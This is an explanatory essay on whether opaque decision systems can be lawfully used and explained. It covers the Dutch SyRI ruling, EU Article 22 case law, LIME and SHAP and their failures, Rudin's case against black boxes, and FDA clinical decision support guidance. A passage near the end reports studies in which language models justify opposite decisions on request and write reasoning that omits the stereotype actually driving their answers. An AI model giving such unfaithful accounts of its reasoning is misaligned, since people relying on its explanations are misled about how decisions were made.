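The Dutch government lost the use of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a fraud-detection system, because it would not reveal how the system worked. SyRI linked records from tax offices, municipalities, benefits agencies and other public bodies, then applied a "risk model" to identify people who might be committing fraud. The law permitted 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes and benefits. A match could lead to a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating and could stay on file for two years without anyone having to tell them.

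A coalition of civil-society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade-union federation joined them. They suspected the state of using deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to profile citizens. The state replied that SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person could follow. But it refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

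The Hague District Court wrote in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct, because the state had given it no objectively verifiable information. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed for it. It also accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, but found that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The SyRI legislation therefore had no binding effect.

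The opacity that counted against SyRI came from secrecy, not from the model's complexity. If the state was telling the truth, an official could easily have explained the decision tree. The judgment is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a neural network that the government had fully disclosed but could not explain. It does show that a government cannot expect judges to take its word that a system is simple. Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out that without information about the model, people under suspicion could hardly challenge the government's decision to investigate them.

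Before the ruling, the government applied SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014 and launched five more after the law took effect. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal the ruling. A rule requiring the state to disclose the model to an independent reviewer before the first project would have exposed the problem much earlier.

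### Whether a human signature is enough

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. The SCHUFA judgment makes this harder for companies that buy scores. If a bank turns down almost everyone with a low score, the scoring company has already made an automated decision, even if a bank employee signs each refusal.

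If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants who score below its usual limit, the score plainly determines the outcome. If its staff look at savings and job prospects and approve 40 of them, the score looks more like one piece of evidence. The CJEU set no threshold between these two cases. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 would do best to record how often its employees depart from the score, since a signature alone is weak evidence that an employee exercised judgment.

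A bank that builds its own model may have a stronger argument that its scores are not themselves decisions. The CJEU was concerned that a scoring company held the information while a separate lender made the decision, a problem that does not arise when one bank does both. But the judges defined "decision" broadly enough to include a score, so an applicant could argue that the same reasoning applies to the bank. The bank would answer that its employee made the decision, and the judgment does not establish how carefully an employee must review a case for that to be true.

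The Hague District Court ruled against SyRI even though the government could not impose a penalty based on a risk report alone and officials had to investigate first. The claimants argued that the report was a prohibited automated decision because merely removing false matches before sending it was not meaningful human intervention. The court did not decide that question. It based its ruling on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies whether or not a decision is fully automated, and found that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no penalty followed. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation when a human makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system.

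### How far people can use these rights

A company in the EU can lawfully use a model whose internal workings nobody understands if it has a legal ground under Article 22 and can give each person who asks an accurate and intelligible account of their result. It cannot use complexity or trade secrecy as a reason to give no account at all. A company that does may still face few consequences, because Article 15 requires an explanation only on request. An American lender has to notify everyone it refuses, but a European company may never find out whether it can explain its model if its customers never ask.

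The two judgments contain no figures on how often people ask for an explanation, but they show that insisting on one can take years. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018. The CJEU ruled more than five years later and left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. CK's dispute was over a phone contract, which few people would pursue for that long. She already had a final court order in her favour in October 2019, but when the CJEU confirmed her right to an explanation in February 2025, the Vienna court still had to enforce it.

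Regulators can act without waiting for someone to invoke Article 22, because its prohibition applies either way. But OQ's regulator rejected her complaint, and the authority responsible for enforcing CK's order accepted the agency's "equal weighting" as sufficient, so both women had to take these public bodies to court.

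## Explanation methods put to the test, and the call to ban black boxes

Neither the CFPB nor the CJEU told companies how to find the reasons behind a complicated model's decision. Many data scientists use LIME or SHAP, post-hoc methods published in 2016 and 2017, shortly before the GDPR took effect. Researchers have since tested whether the explanations are true, whether different methods agree, and whether the explanations help anybody.

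### LIME: a simple model around one case

A model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply close to a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. Suppose a program has sorted an online post into the category "atheism" and an analyst wants to know why. With LIME, the analyst's software takes these steps:

1. It describes the post as a list of words, each either present or absent.
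2. It makes many variants of the post by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the original model on every variant and records the output.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the real post.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs, using only a few words and paying most attention to the variants with large weights. The coefficients of those few words are the explanation.

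In symbols, LIME searches for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *f* is the original model, *π* is the weighting by closeness, *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near the case, and *Ω* penalises complexity. The analyst decides how fast the weights shrink with distance and how many words *g* may use.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

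LIME's inventors acknowledged that if the original model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will imitate it well there. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, or features. The gain is the difference between the model's output for this person and a base value, which is what one would predict without knowing anything about her. Feature *i* receives the credit

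φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. If the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in output when *i* is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. A model with 20 features has about half a million such groups for each feature, so software usually estimates the average.

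Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up credits, only this formula has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the full difference between the prediction and the base value, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never drops if the model changes to rely on it as much or more. That gave SHAP a firmer mathematical basis than LIME, which sets its weights by rules of thumb.

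The formula does not specify how to compute *v*(*S*), however. A model cannot run on an incomplete application, so the analyst has to fill in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee averaged the model's output over plausible values, and simplified this by treating the features as independent or by substituting average values. Another option is to take the missing values from a single comparison case, called the baseline.

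Suppose a lender's model approves applicants (output 1) if they have both a steady job and two years at the same address, and refuses everyone else (output 0). An applicant who has both wants to know why she was approved. One analyst compares her with someone who has neither (0,0), while another compares her with someone who has a steady job but has just moved (1,0).

| Order of revealing the facts | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (1,0) |
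|---|---|---|
| Job, then address | job 0, address 1 | job 0, address 1 |
| Address, then job | job 1, address 0 | job 0, address 1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | job ½, address ½ | job 0, address 1 |

With the baseline (0,0), whichever fact is revealed last completes the pair and gets the credit, so each fact receives half. With (1,0), the job is already in place, so revealing it changes nothing and the address gets all the credit. Both analysts applied the formula correctly and honestly, yet they report different reasons. The second report is especially easy to misread because the job gets no credit, even though the applicant would be refused without it.

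The choice of comparison matters even more for a refusal. If an applicant with neither a job nor a settled address is compared with the person who has just moved, who is also refused, there is no difference in outcome to divide, and SHAP gives both facts zero. SHAP gives each fact minus one half if the analyst compares her with an approved applicant instead. American lenders make a similar choice when they pick the comparison group for a scorecard, but the official commentary at least describes two acceptable groups.

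### Does the explanation depend on the model?

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a neural network supposedly relied. In one experiment, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, until no trained weights remained. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

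Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, changed as they should when the weights were random, and so did maps from a method called GradCAM. But maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People could easily have mistaken these maps for insight into the network, because the outline of a bird is a plausible reason for calling something a bird.

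Later work made the findings about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test results depend on the images used. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed a modified version of the test, which used tasks designed so that the researchers knew which object determined the label. The idea behind the test still holds despite this criticism, and an inspector could use it by giving a lender's explanation software a deliberately ruined model and checking whether the reasons changed.

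Adebayo and colleagues studied images rather than tabular data such as loan applications. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison using SHAP on a table of breast cancer data. It found that the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. The paper plotted only a few cases and did not test this systematically, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a reasonable-looking SHAP chart as evidence of a reasonable model.

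### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

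The researchers then measured how much six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, disagreed on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables, the German Credit data on 1,000 loan applicants and records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which has 20 features. They usually disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression models, which are simpler.

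For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked patches of the image (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient-based methods that ranked individual pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures how a tiny change in the input would affect the output, while SHAP measures a difference from a baseline that may be far from the input. But the person who receives an explanation rarely knows which of these it measures, and the people who produce it often have no good way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations of the same prediction, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule,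 such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### What a credit cannot tell an applicant

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. The average score is 50, and an applicant who earns €40,000 scores 60. SHAP credits her income with +10, because the credits must add up to the difference between her score and the average. That credit would be the same whether the score rises, falls or stays level above €40,000, so she can't infer from it that earning more would raise her score further.

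Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that adding more features does not remove the problem. Their theorem covers every method that is "complete", meaning its credits add up to the difference from the baseline, and "linear", meaning it considers each feature on its own when the features do not interact. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

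Take one model whose score rises with income near the applicant's salary and another whose score falls. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, there are versions of both that give income exactly the same credit, because one can adjust how each behaves far from the applicant until the credits match. Anyone who sees only the credit cannot tell the two apart. In the language of statistical tests,

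specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any way of drawing the conclusion from the credit. Someone who recognises falling models 80% of the time will therefore also misjudge some rising model at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

This result concerns the worst case. It does not apply to linear models, and the models people actually train may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 test cases, and shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on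 images.

They advised deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The theorem does not apply to the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested, because a company gets it by rerunning the model in this way. A European company that sends people a list of SHAP values is in a weaker position.

### Work since 2025

Rerunning the model also has a limit. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have passed with €4,000 more income, but she will probably assume that €5,000 more would also be enough. If the model can behave arbitrarily from one application to the next, the explanation doesn't support that assumption.

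*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this worry precise by defining when an explanation is informative. If someone knows only a model's general type and its decision in one case, many models remain possible. An explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models, with complexity measured by how well the set could fit random noise. By this standard, neither gradients nor counterfactual explanations ("you would have passed if...") are informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

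The explanations become informative if one also knows something about the model, for instance that the score cannot change too quickly or that the tree is shallow. A company can also vouch that its explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. Without such additional information, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. That is a legal judgement, which mathematics cannot settle. Real lenders may well use models that are smoother than the proofs allow for, but an applicant has no way of knowing whether her lender does.

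Some of the same researchers developed the idea into a format in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Their sample card tells a refused applicant that she would get the loan if she opened a savings account with 100 Deutsche Marks in it. It adds that more savings would also work, that her housing makes no difference, and that the advice stops being reliable if she opens a current account or if facts such as her job change. An inspector could check such a card by testing applications inside the stated limits and looking for one that fails. The sample describes a decision tree, whose limits are fairly easy to work out. The limits for a large neural network could be much harder to work out, or could be so narrow that the card would be useless to the applicant except as a warning that the advice was fragile.

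Retraining a model can also change the reasons given for its decisions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied features that carry much the same information, such as annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Chance in training can decide which of them the model relies on more, so a second copy trained on the same data may rank them in the opposite order. The researchers found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie between features that the average cannot separate.

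They go too far in arguing that the reason given in an American lender's refusal letter can amount to a coin flip. Their rankings measure a feature's importance across all cases, while the letter concerns one applicant. The lender must also describe the model it actually used, and a ranking can be right about that model even if a similar model would have produced a different one. An average over 25 models would fit this legal duty worse, because 24 of them never scored anyone. The applicant could still fairly complain that chance had decided whether her income or her debts counted more.

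### Explanations between opponents

The developers who used LIME to catch the faulty religion classifier wanted to know the truth about it. A bank that has refused a loan is in a different position, since its explanation may end up in a complaint against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the usefulness of post-hoc explanations depends on this difference. They call a situation cooperative if everyone wants the same thing, as when a company debugs its own model, and adversarial if the parties' interests conflict. Researchers mostly develop explanation methods for cooperative situations, whereas the law mostly calls for explanations in adversarial ones.

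Their argument does not require the bank to lie. A complicated model's decision has no single true reason that everyone could agree on, so the bank has to choose how to explain it. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings and the people it compares the applicant with. It can also choose among models that perform equally well but yield different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (many decision trees combined) that agreed on 94% of predictions. The two models' SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

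Explanations of the "you would have passed if" kind leave as much room for choice. For a typical complicated model trained on the German Credit data, the researchers counted more than 100 different explanations for each applicant, and a bank could pick whichever suited it. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

An examiner who has the model can test whether an explanation is consistent with it, but Bordt and colleagues point out that testing the decisions directly would then usually be better. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the bank this discretion must forbid the black box and require a model that is readable or otherwise constrained.

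That conclusion seems too quick, because a regulator could remove much of the bank's discretion by prescribing one method, its settings and a reference group, much as the American commentary names two averages for scorecards. To influence the explanation, the bank would then have to manipulate the model, which is harder than choosing a convenient chart. The prescribed explanation would still be one of many possible, but the bank would not have chosen it. Testing decisions directly also serves regulators better than applicants, who cannot test the model themselves and need something they can use in their own case.

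### Whether explanations help people decide

Even accurate explanations would do little good if people drew the wrong conclusions from them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with people who had no expertise in machine learning, and they were able to pick the better of two text classifiers and improve a bad one by removing words it should have ignored. But people could rely on common sense for these tasks. It is obvious that "Posting" is not a religious word, but few loan officers could tell from a chart that a model gives length of residence too much weight.

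Other experiments were less encouraging. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misunderstood the leading interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. This finding is a problem for both sides of the debate, because the models were meant to be readable without a post-hoc method. If a rule requires explanations so that staff will catch errors, the natural test is to give explanations to only some of the staff and compare how many errors each group catches.

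### Rudin's proposal

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision, such as whether to release a prisoner, if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

Her main argument is that if a separate explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

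An explanation that predicts a black box's output well can still misdescribe how the black box works. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which accused COMPAS of racial bias partly on the basis of a simple model that used race to imitate COMPAS's scores. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can quite accurately imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues that the imitation could not establish what COMPAS used, but she does not claim that COMPAS was fair.

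The lender that approves people with a steady job and two years at one address illustrates the appeal of Rudin's proposal. The two analysts disagreed because they had to split the credit for a decision between two facts, which nobody needs to do if they can read the rule. A scorecard with a dozen lines helps less, since a lender that lists only a few reasons must still choose among them. Readable models are also easier to run correctly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. The judge may not notice the mistake, or may not know that the score ignores how serious the current crime is.

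### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Her proposal would have little effect if interpretable models were hardly ever as accurate as black boxes. Lundberg and Lee assumed that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and this belief was the usual reason for developing post-hoc methods. Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

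She offers two main examples. Three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the models, discovering errors in the data and trying again, and their most accurate models were simple. The diabetes data that Bordt and colleagues used also fit her view, since a linear regression performed about as well there as a random forest.

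These cases show that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but not how often there is none. Rudin is an advocate and chose examples from fields she has worked in. Reoffending may also be a favourable case, because if no model can predict it well, a simple model can't be much less accurate than a complex one. A bank that looks for fraud in thousands of signals per transaction could not infer from COMPAS that three rules would be enough.

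Her proposal depends only on whether a good interpretable model exists for the task at hand, not on the general question, and one can investigate this by trying to build such a model. The difficulty is deciding what "equally" means. If a scorecard were one percentage point less accurate than a black box, it would make 10,000 more wrong decisions per million applicants, and some of those would deny loans to people who should have received them. A regulator would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and whether to tolerate the same difference for every group of applicants.

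The rule would also have to specify who searches for a readable model. Rudin notes that a company which charges for each prediction could lose its profits to a model that fits on an index card, so it has little reason to look hard for one. An outsider with access to the data could search instead. Finding a readable model that does as well on new cases would show that the black box fails the condition, but finding none wouldn't show that it passes, because a better search might still succeed. The rule is therefore easier to enforce against a particular company than compliance is to certify in advance.

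*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) sets a stricter standard. It says that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless absolutely necessary, and that it is unclear whether they ever are. Under this standard, a company would have to justify using a black box rather than wait for someone else to find a replacement.

### Language models, which have no readable substitute

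No scorecard or list of rules can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. Rudin's condition therefore does not restrict the use of language models for such work, since there is no equally accurate interpretable model to use instead. This makes her rule least strict for the systems that people understand least. But the rule applies to tasks rather than technologies. A scorecard can assess loan applications, so a bank that wanted a chatbot to approve loans would have to show that the chatbot was more accurate.

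Where no substitute exists, an organisation has to rely on some kind of explanation. Post-hoc methods perform poorly on text, judging by the news classifier that Krishna and colleagues tested, which was much smaller and simpler than a modern language model. The organisation could instead ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may be no more reliable than Claude's description of how it did addition.

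In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five language models to justify decisions about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The requests came in pairs that were identical except for a detail, such as a name, that suggested a different race or sex. The two explanations in each pair differed in length by 30 words on average, and they differed in tone and in how confident they sounded. The statistical test is weak evidence of bias because it only checks whether the absolute difference between the two texts is greater than zero, and almost any variation in wording would produce such a difference.

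In the experiment, Veldanda told the models what the decision was and asked only for a justification, then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision in the same case. They produced one every time, apart from four technical failures. A language model can thus justify a decision it had no part in making, so a fluent justification is not evidence of how anyone reached the decision. Veldanda also cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, in which models that had given stereotyped answers often wrote out reasoning that never mentioned the stereotype. Examining a model's internal computation might not reveal the real influence either, because circuit-level explanations have also proved unstable.

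## Medical software from 2016 and when a black box may be approved

In the United States, a company may sell hospitals software whose predictions nobody can explain if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it as a medical device. The law therefore does not follow Rudin's proposal, although medical decisions can matter as much as decisions about releasing prisoners. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, a company does not need the FDA's permission if doctors can check the basis of the software's recommendations and the software meets three other criteria.

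### Four criteria for an exemption

The exemption covers some "clinical decision support" software, which helps doctors, nurses and other health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the Act's four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
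2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion excludes most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised, however easy they are to explain. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that 1,059 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 were for radiology. Even a simple, readable rule for measuring a tumour on a scan would need FDA review.

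The fourth criterion concerns explainability. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) argued that doctors surely did not have to understand the code or algorithms, only the clinical basis of a recommendation. The FDA takes a similar view. It recommends that developers describe in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and which patients supplied the data, so that doctors can judge whether their own patients are similar. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data in the individual case. Developers may instead enable independent review in another way.

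One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The doctor sees how the developer selected the studies, how large each was, whether it was randomised, and which most closely match the patient. She can read the studies and disagree with the ranking.

A company that trains a neural network on patient records may have no such studies. It can report how accurate the network was for different groups, but the FDA also thinks doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to the particular patient. The guidance does not settle whether a SHAP chart would be enough.

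At an online meeting in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software based on a large language model could meet the criterion if it sufficiently enabled doctors to review the basis of its recommendations. Such a model might quote a clinical guideline, and the doctor could assess that reason even if it had played no part in the model's computation. But the language models in Veldanda's experiment could justify either of two opposite decisions, so a model might also quote a reputable source in support of bad advice.

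The criterion is hard to enforce. A company can judge for itself whether its software qualifies, although it may ask the FDA. Because the Act refers to what the software is intended to do, the company does not have to prove that doctors actually review anything. The FDA says that some developers may need to test this with users, but the official said the agency had no specific recommendations for such tests. The agency may ask a company about its tests if it doubts that the software qualifies.

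### How the FDA changed its reading

The FDA first published final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes it as much narrower than the 2019 draft. To qualify, software had to offer the doctor options rather than a specific diagnosis or treatment, and it could not support time-critical decisions. An FDA graphic listed risk scores among the outputs that would make software a device. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) criticised parts of the guidance as narrower than Congress had intended.

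The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Software that gives only one recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

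The FDA's examples show how small changes to a program can alter its treatment.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules | One output is clinically appropriate, and the other criteria are met |
| Predicts the same problems within the next 24 hours | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
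| Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Device | The data fail the first two criteria |
| Sounds an alarm for suspected sepsis | Device | It gives a specific, time-critical output |

The rule on urgent decisions reflects the fact that an explanation is useless to a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and says urgency makes it worse. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if the company can explain every alert.

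### What a device must show instead

Software that counts as a device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices typically need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Companies must provide evidence of equivalence, or of safety and effectiveness, but can do so without explaining why the software flagged a particular scan.

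Lawmakers have in effect let companies choose between explaining their software and giving evidence of its performance, but public documents often contain little or none of that evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the decision summaries, in which the FDA publishes the evidence behind an authorisation, for 691 devices authorised by July 2023, 668 of them through the 510(k) route. Almost half of the summaries did not report the study design, more than half gave no sample size, and about 95% did not describe the patients' demographics. Only six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival.

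Among devices authorised from 2021 onwards, 19% reported checks for demographic bias, up from 2.5% of earlier devices, but the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that hospitals and patient advocates have few other regulatory documents they can routinely consult. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, so the gaps do not prove that its reviewers were careless.

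If developers follow the FDA's recommendations, a doctor may learn more about the data behind an exempt program than she could learn about an authorised one from its public summary. Nobody can easily check whether developers follow them, because the FDA's public list of AI devices covers only authorised products.

Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of their 1,357 devices to registered clinical trials, and just three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they would have missed any that weren't linked there. The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for trials of patient outcomes to be normal.

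### The argument from paracetamol

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses this example to argue that people can reasonably trust a medical product that nobody understands. Citing a 2019 article by London, it attributes trust in medicines mainly to clinical trials and the credibility of the institutions that approve the medicines. Ghassemi and colleagues also argued in 2021 that explanation was the wrong test for medical AI.

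The argument has some force because a treatment with a plausible mechanism may still not work. A trial can compare patients who received a treatment with similar patients who did not, and the result holds whether or not anyone can explain why the treatment worked. If software that detects strokes reduces deaths in a well-run trial, patients have good reason to want their hospitals to use it.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system does not make it trustworthy. They imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs by accepted criteria, except that it lowers a person's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Learning how the algorithm works would make people trust it less. But the example also supports the case for transparency, since people could object to the sports car rule only because they could see it. A trial that measured how many recipients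 survived might never have revealed the rule.

They don't think reliability is enough, either. A system should also be justifiable, which, on the account they find most promising, means there are acceptable ethical reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make an act right, and hold that justification needs only the second kind. A hospital could therefore defend using a black box by citing trial results and a fair distribution of benefits, without knowing what happened inside the model.

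The comparison with drugs is weaker as a defence of the devices now on the market. A new drug needs clinical evidence that it is safe and effective, usually from large randomised trials. Most AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, based on their similarity to an earlier device that may itself have had little clinical testing. Good trials can make up for not knowing how a treatment works, as they did for paracetamol, but few AI devices have had such trials.

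### Why some doctors still want explanations

Drug trials usually test the same molecule that patients will later take, but a model's performance can change when it meets different patients, even if nobody alters the software. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 people with a disease, and a program detects 95% of cases among 900 of them but only 50% among the other 100, who belong to a minority group. It detects 905 cases overall, or 90.5%. In a hospital where half the patients with the disease belong to that group, the program would detect 72.5% of cases.

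The trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found would often have missed such a problem. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. An explanation might reveal that the program relies on a sign of disease that is less common in one group. But a hospital could also discover and measure the difference between groups by testing the program on its own patients. Explanations therefore seem more useful for suggesting what to test than for replacing tests.

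Another argument for explanations is that they help doctors catch mistakes in individual cases. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* recommends giving a short reason with each result and keeping a record that others can review later. The reason could help a doctor notice that a program has mistaken a surgical clip for a lesion, which she could not learn from a trial's average results. This benefit depends on the explanation being accurate and the doctor using it well.

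Doctors also have to answer for their decisions. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* argues that they need reasons that fit accepted medical thinking, though they do not need to follow every computational step. It cites a review that found opacity tolerable in low-risk screening but not in high-risk interventions. Supporters of the drug analogy can reply that a doctor who prescribes paracetamol can defend her decision without knowing how the drug works, because she knows the dose, the side effects and who should avoid it. To defend using an AI device, she would need equivalent facts, such as its error rates for patients like hers, which the public summaries often omit.

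### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

Researchers have tested some of these claims on doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a map highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added. The second increase was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounted to about seven more correct answers out of 875.

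The experiment suggests that the prediction was useful and the explanation added little. But it tested only one kind of explanation, and the overall accuracy does not show whether the maps helped on the scans that the AI got wrong. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated similar image maps as easy to understand and trustworthy, so doctors may like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

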